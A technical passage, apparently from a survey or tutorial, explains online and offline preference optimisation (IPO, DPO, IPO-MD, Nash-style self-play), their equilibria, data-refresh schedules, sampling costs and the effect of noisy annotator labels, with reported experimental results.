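When the preference is certain (p = 1), the simplified loss is τh² minus the policy's log-probability difference. It has the same gradient as τ(h − 1/(2τ))² but a different value. On the egg pair, the simplified loss before any training is 3, which is the reference's log-probability difference with its sign reversed. You therefore can't identify the target from the first logged loss, although you could for the versions in the previous section. The paper also prints the DPO loss without its logarithm and minus sign,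 and minimising that formula would train the policy towards the worse response.

The parameters affect the loss through both the probabilities in h and the choice of responses to sample. The update in step 4 deliberately ignores the second effect, because including it would push the policy towards pairs on which the loss happens to be low, whether or not the responses are good.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that, on average, the resulting update raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. If these updates stop changing the policy, it is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is the best reply to itself. Offline, the h² term covers only the recorded pairs, but when the pairs are sampled from the policy, the term's average gradient is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence.

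### The 2024 summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on a single task, summarisation, with a policy of 770 million parameters. The preference model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 92,820 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, but during policy training it judged summaries of news articles instead. They compared online IPO with online versions of DPO and SLiC, two policy-gradient methods, and IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference. After tuning, they ran each method with three seeds and used PaLM 2 to compare the resulting summaries on 2,000 prompts for every pairing of seeds.

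Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the pairings, and also 60.8% against SLiC. It won 79.1% against the policy-gradient baseline, which used a reward model. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so neither method was clearly better.

The 79.1% is probably too favourable. The researchers chose the baseline checkpoint by training with six settings for 10,000 steps and comparing each result with the starting model. For most other methods, they tried five values of τ, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, and kept whichever did best against that baseline checkpoint. This favoured policies that were good at beating that checkpoint in particular. DPO and IPO went through the same selection, so the comparison between them is fairer.

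The best values of τ were 5 for DPO and 1 for IPO. With these values, the two methods have almost the same target for a 70% preference, 0.17 nats for DPO and 0.20 for IPO, but at 99% DPO's target is 0.92 and IPO's is 0.49. DPO did not receive far less regularisation overall, so IPO's advantage may come from its weaker response to near-certain preferences.

A τ of 1 is hard to reconcile with such high win rates if the code summed log-probabilities over tokens. If the preference model ranked all responses with certainty, the exact solution at τ = 1 would beat the reference in only 58% of comparisons. Yet online IPO won 79.1% of comparisons against a baseline that was chosen for its results against the starting model. The code may have averaged log-probabilities over tokens, or training may have moved the policy past the optimum. Either way, other developers should check how far their own policy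 moves before copying this value.

In the appendix, the online methods did much better than their offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues concede that the setting strongly favoured online training, because the starting policy could already write good summaries and so produced useful samples from the first step.

### Why new samples help

A preference model trained on the offline dataset contains no more human judgement than the dataset does, so it is not obvious why online training should do better. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations, mostly with the IPO loss. (Their main formula puts the target at τ/2, but the appendix implies the usual 1/(2τ).)

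A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets in place of human judges. The datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons between chatbots. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. Online runs used the same labels to train a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which then judged the policy's samples. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, though by less on harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the online policies' lead, because the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, τ and training lengths, while the online runs all used one setting.

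| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online runs see more varied responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Still well below online, except on chatbot comparisons |
| Offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Little better than the starting policy |
| Preference models classify pairs better than offline policies do | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Preference models were more accurate, but accuracy did not predict a policy's win rate |
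| Losses that contrast two responses cause the problem | Train only to imitate the preferred response | The gap remained, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed only slowly |

The first test separates the effect of the training pairs from the effect of their order. Training offline on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling keeps the same pairs, but the policy no longer trains on each one soon after generating it. A little shuffling did no harm, while more of it made the results much worse. The pairs therefore need to be recent, though not necessarily from the latest version of the policy.

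The failure of high-quality data is more surprising. Under IPO's theory, training on pairs from a strong policy should produce a better policy, but this assumes that any response could appear in the data. A strong policy rarely generates the responses that the starting policy would, so its pairs show which of two good summaries is better but give little information about how the starting policy should change its own. The most effective fix was to draw at least one response in each pair from the starting policy. Making the two responses more different did not help by itself.

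Classification accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a policy's responses. Offline policies learned to classify 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. In online training, the pairs change whenever the policy does, so the policy never learns to classify a fixed set.

The case against the first explanation is weaker for large models. When Tang and colleagues scaled up the policy, the results with shuffled data moved closer to the online results on two of three tasks. With the imitation loss, shuffled data already did about as well as online training. Variety may therefore account for more of the gap in current models, which are far larger than most of the policies in these experiments. That variety would still be hard to exploit, because collecting the varied data required an online run.

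Refreshing the data also has a theoretical justification. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a lower bound on the data needed by any learner that samples only from the starting policy, and finds that such a learner can need exponentially more data than one trained on-policy. If the starting policy writes a good answer once in a million samples, a fixed dataset will probably not contain one, but a policy that improves in stages can make good answers more likely at each stage.

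Online training does not prevent over-optimisation. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the win rate rose and then fell online as well, and the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data.

### Labels from a prompted language model

A developer can also get labels without training a preference model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, sampled two responses from a small PaLM 2 policy and prompted a much larger PaLM 2 model to choose between them. They averaged the larger model's scores over both orders of the responses, then updated the policy with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss.

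On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred online IPO to offline IPO in 64.8% of comparisons and offline IPO in 3.7%, with ties in the rest. For DPO, the figures were 63.7% and 7.7%. The IPO sample may have been as small as 54 comparisons, since the percentages match 35 wins, 17 ties and 2 losses, but even that would be a clear result. With another model as judge, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

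The offline runs used human labels on responses collected in advance, while the online runs used the large model's labels on the policy's own responses. The improvement could therefore come from the responses, the labels or both. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving all their labels from the same source.

A prompted judge's preferences are easy to change. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and response quality stayed above the starting model's. Making the same change to a trained preference model would normally require new training data. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises the method for relying on binary choices and for applying offline losses without adapting them to online training. Soft labels address part of this criticism, since an averaged score can serve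 as p.

### How often to refresh the data

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems and, separately, on user requests, using several values of s, the number of updates between refreshes. They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an online reinforcement learning method that scores each response against the average of its group. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 results below, and GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard results. All figures are percentages.

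| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the data, even infrequently, produced most of the improvement over offline training. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On ArenaHard, however, refreshing every 10 updates (s = 10) gave a score seven points below fully online training, a gap much larger than the confidence intervals of about two points. The paper describes semi-online and online training as similar, which fits its other results better than this one.

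Part of the gain on mathematics may come from updating the reference policy rather than from new samples. The online and semi-online runs updated it along with the generating model, which gave them more freedom to move away from the original model than the offline run, which kept it fixed. On user requests, every DPO run had a fixed reference and the same τ, so the large gap there is better evidence that new samples help.

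The same number of updates can also cover very different fractions of the prompt set. On user requests, s = 100 was too unstable to use. That run had only 1,000 prompts and a batch size of 32, so 100 updates covered the whole set about three times before the responses were refreshed. On mathematics, 100 updates at a batch size of 64 used 6,400 of more than 250,000 prompts. It makes sense to set the interval as a fraction of a pass through the prompts, and to shorten it if quality drops just before each refresh.

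*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO, which labels new responses in rounds, consistently had a higher win rate against the starting model than offline DPO. It proposes an offline substitute because repeated generation and labelling are expensive. However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports, citing earlier studies, that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and greatly reduce performance.

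Lanchantin and colleagues also saw such instability, and reduced it by raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant that stops the optimiser from magnifying tiny gradients. They used 10^−4 for mathematics and 10^−8 for user requests. They also found that adding an imitation term for the chosen response did not help online, probably because the log-probabilities of chosen responses did not fall much without it. This suggests that displacement, a common problem offline, was mild in these runs.

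The gains did not carry over to other tasks. Online training on user requests lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Adding mathematics problems to the same run raised the score to 57.3% and also improved results on user requests, so the prompts should cover the abilities the developer wants to keep.

### Samples, pairs and labels

Online IPO needs only two samples per prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common recipe for online DPO that samples several responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which makes the preference clearer. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a preference of about 76% for the higher-scoring response. The best and worst of eight responses differ by 2.8 on average, which corresponds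 to about 94%.

Selecting the highest- and lowest-scored responses gives a clearer preference, but the two are then no longer independent samples, and IPO's h² term acts as a KL penalty on the policy's ordinary output only when they are. It also favours responses that the judge has mistakenly scored too high or too low. Two random samples are therefore safer for IPO, though larger groups could be tried as an experiment if most pairs are near-ties. Near-ties should stay in the batch because their near-zero targets hold the policy close to its reference.

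When a verifier only marks answers right or wrong, extra samples serve a different purpose: they make it more likely that a prompt has both a correct and an incorrect answer to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. Sampling more responses per prompt helps, but with diminishing returns. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. DPO did not noticeably improve when it used every correct–incorrect pair for a prompt instead of one random pair.

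A judge that compares two responses directly should score them in both orders. Tang and colleagues randomised the order when training their preference model, but found that some position bias remained and that the policy exploited it. Suppose the model gives y a 75% chance of being preferred when y comes first, and gives y′ a 35% chance when y′ comes first. The second result implies 65% for y, so the average is p = 0.7. Tang and colleagues kept only the sign of the difference between the two outputs. This removes the position bias, but it also turns p = 0.7 into a hard label and moves the target at τ = 0.1 from 2 nats back to 5. Averaging keeps the strength of the preference, which is useful if the probabilities are accurate.

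### Whether to update the reference

It is easier to start with a fixed reference, because τ then keeps the same meaning for the whole run. If the win rate is still rising when h reaches its targets, lowering τ or updating the reference will let the policy move further.

Yet a fixed reference does not guarantee stability. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, response lengths collapsed when the reference stayed fixed, and the validation reward fell with them. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training, and this pattern became extreme in the unstable runs. Runs with an updated reference gradually produced longer answers. On user requests, where the reference stayed fixed, responses grew longer, probably because the reward model favoured length. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, *BPO* (2024) found that semi-online DPO could outperform on-policy DPO when the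 reference was updated more often.

Updating the reference model resets every h to zero, so h no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. Anyone who updates the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original model and measure the policy's KL divergence from it.

### What sampling and labelling cost

Calandriello and colleagues trained for 30,000 updates with 32 prompts per batch, which required 1.92 million responses and 960,000 labelled pairs. The human dataset behind their preference model had about a tenth as many comparisons. Each run took roughly 36 hours on 16 TPU chips, Google's machine-learning processors, even though the policy had only 770 million parameters. Having people label every pair would be infeasible for most developers, so people usually train or check the automatic judge instead.

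The type of judge affects how quickly computation grows with the number of samples. For eight responses, a reward model needs eight runs, while a preference model needs 28 to compare every pair once, or 56 to compare them in both orders. With two responses, a preference model needs only two runs to cover both orders. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses. In semi-online training, the generating model can produce the next responses while the policy trains. If generation and labelling take as long as the updates, running them alongside the updates can nearly halve the total time.

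Offline training remains reasonable when each response is very expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it for research agents, whose responses are long sequences of searches and other actions. A fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and pairing its two best attempts with its two worst gave up to four comparisons per task, about 21,000 in all. DPO then trained the same model on these comparisons. For a developer who can afford only one round of sampling, responses from the starting policy are a better use of the money than responses from a stronger but very different model. A second round, sampled from the trained policy, will show whether more rounds are worth paying for.

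## Choosing which responses to compare, and where training converges

Online and offline IPO minimise the same loss, but they can produce different policies even with perfect labels and unlimited data. IPO rewards a response for its win rate, which depends on the responses it is compared with. Those responses come from the dataset in offline training and from the policy itself in online training.

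### When the opponents matter

With only two possible responses, the mix of opponents doesn't change IPO's best gap. Suppose A beats B with probability p and makes up a share m of the samples. A response wins half of its comparisons with a copy of itself, so A's win rate is (1 − m)p + m/2 and B's is m(1 − p) + (1 − m)/2. The difference is p − ½ for every m, so IPO's best gap is (p − ½)/τ as long as the data contain both responses.

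A third response changes this. If C makes up a share m_C of the samples, A's win rate exceeds B's by

(1 − m_C)(p(A ≻ B) − ½) + m_C(p(A ≻ C) − p(B ≻ C)).

The second term does not depend on how A compares with B. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but A's win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4m_C, so B overtakes A once C makes up more than a quarter of the samples. With a uniform reference, τ = 0.1 and equal numbers of all three in the data, IPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.56 and 0.04. If the compared responses are instead sampled from the policy as it trains, the probabilities settle at 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. B leads on the fixed dataset only because it beats C so often, though neither trained policy produces C often.

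*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, for any number of responses from three up, there are consistent preferences under which the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. No single sampling distribution always puts the majority favourite first. A suitable one exists for each set of preferences, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the preferences the developer is trying to learn.

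The choice of opponents can't change IPO's ranking, relative to the reference, if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that when A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The example breaks this rule because A beats C less often than B does. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy the rule.

The choice of responses to compare can still change the size of the gaps. If responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −5, A and B each beat C more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with C barely separate A from B. At τ = 0.1, IPO's gap between A and B is 0.27 nats if C makes up 90% of the samples and 2.1 nats if it makes up 10%. IPO therefore separates good responses only weakly when most of the dataset is poor responses, and it produces a more concentrated policy at the same τ when most are good.

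The four-action matrix of Azar and colleagues, from the derivation of the loss, shows a milder effect. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the best policies are:

| Source of the comparisons | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions equally often | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| The policy itself | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

The second row comes from starting with the policy in the first row, computing each action's win rate against the current policy, finding the best policy for those win rates, and repeating. Four repetitions are enough to get the values to two decimal places. Action y4 leads in both rows, but y1 loses most of its advantage over y2 and y3 in the second. That advantage came largely from beating y2 99% of the time, and y1 is now rarely compared with y2. Most comparisons are with y4, which beats the other three actions equally often.

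### The equilibrium of the preference game

A policy trained on its own samples has a moving target, because each update also changes its opponents. Game theory describes where this process can stop. Let two players each choose a policy, π₁ and π₂, and let p(π₁ ≻ π₂) be the probability that a response from the first beats a response from the second. The first player's payoff is

p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

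and the second player's is the same with the roles exchanged. The two payoffs always add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The game treats both players alike, so one policy can serve for both.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO can stop only at this equilibrium. Write p(y ≻ π) for the win rate of response y against policy π. The proof uses the solution to the offline problem:

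1. Hold the opponent fixed at μ. The opponent's KL term is then a constant, and the first player's problem is IPO's original objective. The best reply is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ) / τ).
2. The IPO loss on pairs sampled from μ has its minimum at this best reply.
3. Online IPO samples from the current policy but treats the samples as fixed data. Its gradient is therefore zero only if the policy minimises the loss on its own samples, which means that π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π) / τ).
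4. Such a policy is the best reply to itself, so both players can use it and neither can gain by changing.

Only one policy satisfies the condition in step 3. Suppose π and ρ both do. Take the logarithm of each condition, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and sum over all responses. The left-hand side becomes KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π). On the right, every pair of responses appears in both orders, and the terms cancel because p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. Both divergences are therefore zero, so the policies are the same.

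The expected gradient also points in the direction of self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. The loss for a pair with preference probability p is h² − (2p − 1)h/τ, plus a constant. Let u(y) be log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so that h = u(y) − u(y′). Exchanging y and y′ leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient through y′ has the same average as the gradient through y, and the total is

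2E[(2h − (2p − 1)/τ) ∇log π(y)].

Any term that does not depend on y drops out, because probabilities sum to one and the average of ∇log π(y) under π is therefore zero. Averaging over y′ leaves

−(4/τ) E[(p(y ≻ π) − τu(y)) ∇log π(y)].

The expectation equals the gradient of the win rate against the frozen copy, minus τ times the gradient of the KL divergence. Minimising the loss therefore moves the policy in the same direction as self-play, with the gradient scaled by 4/τ. An ordinary policy gradient would use y′ only for comparison, whereas IPO updates the probabilities of both responses. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which updating both makes the gradient less noisy, but they don't show that language models satisfy it.

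Like the uniqueness proof for offline IPO, step 3 assumes that training can set every response's probability freely, so training a real network may stop somewhere other than the equilibrium. Even under that assumption, the proof doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, only that it cannot stop anywhere else.

### Why online DPO stops elsewhere

Online DPO stops when, for every response y, the average of σ(τh(y, y′)) over the policy's own samples equals y's actual win rate, where σ is the logistic function. At the equilibrium, τh is the difference between two win rates, so it lies between −1 and 1, and σ(τh) lies between 27% and 73%. If any response has an equilibrium win rate outside that second range, online DPO can't stop at the equilibrium.

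With two responses, online DPO converges to τh = log(p / (1 − p)) and online IPO converges to τh = p − ½. These agree only when people are evenly split between the responses (p = ½).

This isn't necessarily a defect. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the RLHF solution is a stopping point of online DPO if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a developer who believes in the underlying rewards may want that policy. When preferences don't follow the model, DPO's stopping point has no comparable interpretation as the solution of this game.

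### IPO-MD: sampling from a mixture

A policy that trains only on its own samples can lose contact with the responses it started from. IPO-MD, the variant proposed by Calandriello and colleagues, takes both responses in each pair from a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−α) · π_ref(y)^α.

The loss and the judge stay the same. Setting α = 0 gives online IPO, and α = 1 takes all samples from the reference. Unlike drawing some responses from each model, sampling from a geometric mixture favours responses that are reasonably likely under both, and makes a response rare if either model gives it almost no probability.

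IPO-MD approximates sampling from this mixture one token at a time, because normalising the exact mixture requires a sum over all responses. For each token, it runs both models, adds 1 − α times the policy's log-probabilities to α times the reference's, normalises the result and samples from it.

The token-by-token version can differ considerably from the exact mixture. Suppose both models open with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. They agree on the rest of the answer after "Yes", but after "No" there are two possible continuations, and each model gives 99% probability to a different one. At α = 0.5, the exact mixture opens with "Yes" 83% of the time, because every answer that begins with "No" is unlikely under one of the models. The token-by-token version opens with "Yes" 50% of the time, because it can't take later disagreement into account.

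With exact sampling, IPO-MD stops when the policy is the best reply to its own mixture:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π_mix) / τ).

Raising both sides to the power 1 − α and multiplying by π_ref(y)^α turns the left-hand side into the mixture:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((1 − α) p(y ≻ π_mix) / τ).

This is the equilibrium condition with τ/(1 − α) in place of τ. At τ = 1, the mixing weights of 0.125 and 0.25 that Calandriello and colleagues tried give τ/(1 − α) values of 1.14 and 1.33. However, the policy at this more strongly regularised equilibrium is the mixture, and the network that the developer trains and deploys is the best reply to that mixture at the original τ. In the four-action example at τ = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the mixture gives y4 a probability of 0.69, while the trained policy gives it 0.80, the same as without mixing. Raising τ directly is therefore a better way to make the deployed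 policy more conservative.

Calandriello and colleagues also give a formula for IPO-MD's gradient away from the stopping point. Its proof assumes that ∇log π(y) averages to zero under the mixture, which is generally true only under π itself. The stopping point does not depend on that formula. Since IPO-MD did no better than online IPO in the summarisation experiment, the main argument for mixing is stability.

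### Cycling and collapse over repeated rounds

Online IPO takes one small step before it samples again. Many developers instead collect a batch, train on it for a long time and then start another round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies the extreme case, in which every round reaches the exact IPO optimum for its data. Two settings link one round to the next (the symbols here differ from the paper's):

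- ω is the share of samples that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source.
- ρ is the weight of the current policy in the next round's reference, which is proportional to π^ρ · π_ref^(1−ρ).

Consider three responses that beat each other in a cycle, each winning with probability ½ + a, with a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source. The uniform policy is the equilibrium, but any small deviation from it leads to persistent oscillation if

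ρ² + a²ω²/(3τ²) > 1.

Training oscillates because each round moves the policy too far towards whatever beats the previous policy. If the winner of each pair wins 75% of the time, the reference stays fixed and all samples come from the policy, this happens whenever τ is below 0.144. At τ = 0.1, the left-hand side is 2.1. Taking half of the samples from the fixed source lowers it to 0.52, and small deviations then die out. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference (ρ = 1), training oscillates at every τ.

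For arbitrary preferences, the paper proves that the rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point if

ρ + ω‖P − ½‖/(2τ) < 1,

where P is the matrix of preference probabilities and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. This condition is cautious. For the four-action matrix, the singular value is 0.63, so with ρ = 0 and ω = 1 the theorem guarantees convergence only for τ above 0.32. The calculation earlier in this section converged within a few rounds at 0.1.

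The singular value can also grow with the number of responses, which makes the condition hard to use for text. A different argument avoids this problem when the reference is fixed. If two policies differ by a total variation distance of d, any response's win rates against them differ by at most d, and the best replies to them differ by at most d/(2τ). The rounds therefore converge for any number of responses when τ is above 0.5. But with τ that large, IPO can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 7.4, which is too little for most purposes. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that repeated best replies converge at a geometric rate when a norm of the preference structure is below 1. When such conditions don't hold, a developer needs to use smaller steps or check for oscillation.

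Cycles are not the only danger. Setting the next policy equal to the current one shows where the rounds can settle when ρ is below 1:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ) / (τ(1 − ρ))),

where μ is the final sampling distribution. Updating the reference therefore weakens the regularisation, whereas IPO-MD's mixing strengthens it. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the final policy is as weakly regularised as it would be at τ = 0.01 with a fixed reference. Under strictly strongly transitive preferences, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the policy concentrates on the top response as ω/(τ(1 − ρ)) grows. At ρ = 1, it ends up giving that response a probability of one. If the judge is right, the top response is at least the best one, but the policy loses all variety, and a judge's small bias towards one style would have the same effect.

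To test the theory, the paper built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses that people scored on several attributes. Each matrix compared four responses to a prompt, with a randomly chosen attribute deciding each pair. This produced 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a larger ρ or ω/τ increased the average oscillation in the cyclic cases and reduced variety in the transitive ones. The simulations support the mathematics but involve no language model. They also can't show how common cycles are in human judgement, because comparing pairs on different attributes creates cycles artificially.

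### Smaller steps towards the equilibrium

Several methods aim for an equilibrium without switching to a best reply in each round. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced Nash-MD, from which Calandriello and colleagues took the mixture used in IPO-MD. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced INPO. SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) drops the fixed reference. EGPO, from *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), computes a trial step before the real one. In the table, η is the step size, T is the number of updates, and π_mix gives the reference a weight of α = ητ. The guarantees come from Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

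| Method | Next policy is proportional to | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | π · exp(η p(y ≻ π)) | The average of all policies approaches an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty |
| INPO | π_mix · exp(η p(y ≻ π)) | The last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium, with error of order 1/T |
| Nash-MD | π_mix · exp(η p(y ≻ π_mix)) | The same, if the step size suits the length of the run |
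| EGPO | π_mix · exp(η p(y ≻ π_trial)) | The last policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per update |

The difference between the average policy and the last one matters for language models because, to use a guarantee for the average, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each response. SPPO's update is the round with ρ = 1 and ω = 1 from the previous analysis, with 1/η in place of τ. In a preference cycle, its last policy therefore keeps oscillating, even though the average may be close to equilibrium. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places SPPO and INPO in one framework with the same squared penalty on rewards, and identifies the pull towards the reference as what INPO adds.

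INPO and Nash-MD differ only in the opponent. Zhou and colleagues point out that INPO's guarantee depends on an unverified assumption that the policy never moves far from the reference during training. With a fixed step size, Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium quickly but then levels off at a distance from it, and smaller steps reduce that distance. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends a Nash-MD-style step to conversations by replacing each reply's immediate win rate with an estimate of its long-run value.

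EGPO counters the tendency to chase a moving opponent by taking an ordinary step to get π_trial, then returning to the starting point and taking the real step against π_trial. The error of MPO (magnetic preference optimisation) also shrinks by a constant factor. ONPO, an optimistic method, needs fewer updates than SPPO to come close to the unregularised equilibrium, but its guarantee again covers only the average.

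Zhou and colleagues implement EGPO with a version of the IPO loss that separates two roles of sampling. One distribution supplies the pair y and y′ whose gap the loss adjusts, and the opponent y″ comes from the policy. The loss is

(h(y, y′) − [I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″)] / τ)²,

where each I is 1 if the first response beats the second and 0 otherwise. If training can set each probability freely, only the opponents affect the optimum, as long as the pairs cover every response. The theory draws the pairs uniformly from all responses. Uniformly random text would be meaningless, so the experiments sampled from the policy at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

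EGPO's guarantee requires a step size below 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.1, halving the bound on the distance to the equilibrium would take about 14,000 updates. For a language model, K is so large that the theorem gives no useful estimate of training time. If the win rates are noisy, the policy approaches the equilibrium only to within a distance that depends on the noise.

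In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to act as the judge and trained another on safety prompts for ten epochs with each method. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the reference in 77.4% of comparisons. An online IPO version of Nash-MD reached 72.9%, online IPO with single steps 72.8%, and MPO 71.9%. Nash-MD with a conventional policy gradient reached 55.2%, so two implementations of the same method differed by more than most of the methods did. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51% to 53% of the time. The same judge supplied the training signal, selected the checkpoints and scored them, so the results measure optimisation against that judge and could hide over-optimisation.

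### Whether an equilibrium is the right goal

The main argument for an equilibrium is that, without a KL penalty, its policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. This doesn't require choosing a dataset of opponents or assuming that a single score explains all preferences. If one response beats every other in a majority of comparisons, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the three-response example, B came first with the fixed dataset, but the majority favourite came first with self-play.

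The penalty weakens this guarantee by a known amount. The equilibrium's payoff is at least one half against any opponent, so a rival can win at most

½ + τ[KL(rival ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

At τ = 0.1, a policy that diverges from the reference policy by 2 nats more than the equilibrium policy does could beat the equilibrium policy in up to 70% of comparisons. In the four-action game, always choosing y4 beats the equilibrium policy 55% of the time.

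A worst-case guarantee also has drawbacks. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B and 51% prefer A to C, while 95% prefer B to C. The unregularised equilibrium always gives A, even though B loses to A only narrowly and has a higher average win rate against all three responses, at 65% compared with A's 51%. A narrow majority can therefore determine the equilibrium, and neither win rates nor equilibria reflect how strongly each person feels. When majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium picks responses at random, so two users who ask the same question may get conflicting answers.

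A fixed opponent can be the better choice when the developer knows which comparison matters. If the new model only has to improve on the current product, the best opponents are that product's responses, and IPO then has a single, stable optimum. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the equilibrium and IPO on a fixed dataset rank responses in the same order relative to the reference, so the choice of opponent affects the gaps between responses and the quality of the samples, but not the ranking.

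Evidence that real preferences need game theory is also easy to misread. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference, so there was no cycle. They call their judge's preferences non-transitive because MPO had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference, but that is consistent with the same ranking. Even a cycle between policies would not prove that preferences between responses are cyclic. Policies produce mixtures of good and bad responses, and these mixtures can beat each other in a circle, as some sets of dice do, even when everyone agrees on how to rank the individual responses. To find out whether preferences are cyclic, a developer has to collect repeated labels on every pair in a small set of responses.

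## Training on labels from a weak annotator

A weak annotator may be a crowdworker who has a minute per question, or a language model much smaller than the policy. Its labels are cheap, but it picks the wrong response in a noticeable share of comparisons. If these errors are random, a short calculation shows how far they move IPO and DPO from their targets and how to correct for them, but systematic errors need other remedies.

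### How flipped labels move the target

Take a pair on which everybody prefers the same response, and suppose that each recorded label flips with probability ε. The average IPO loss on the pair is

(1 − ε)(h − 1/(2τ))² + ε(h + 1/(2τ))²,

which has its minimum at h = (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the best gap falls from 5 nats to 2. DPO's best gap is log((1 − ε)/ε)/τ, about 8.5 nats, whereas clean labels would push it to infinity.

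If a share p of people prefer the first response, flipping each label with probability ε changes the recorded share to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The table gives the best gaps, in nats, for τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

| True preference | Recorded preference | IPO, clean | IPO, flipped | DPO, clean | DPO, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 66% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
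| 99% | 69.6% | 4.9 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 8.3 |
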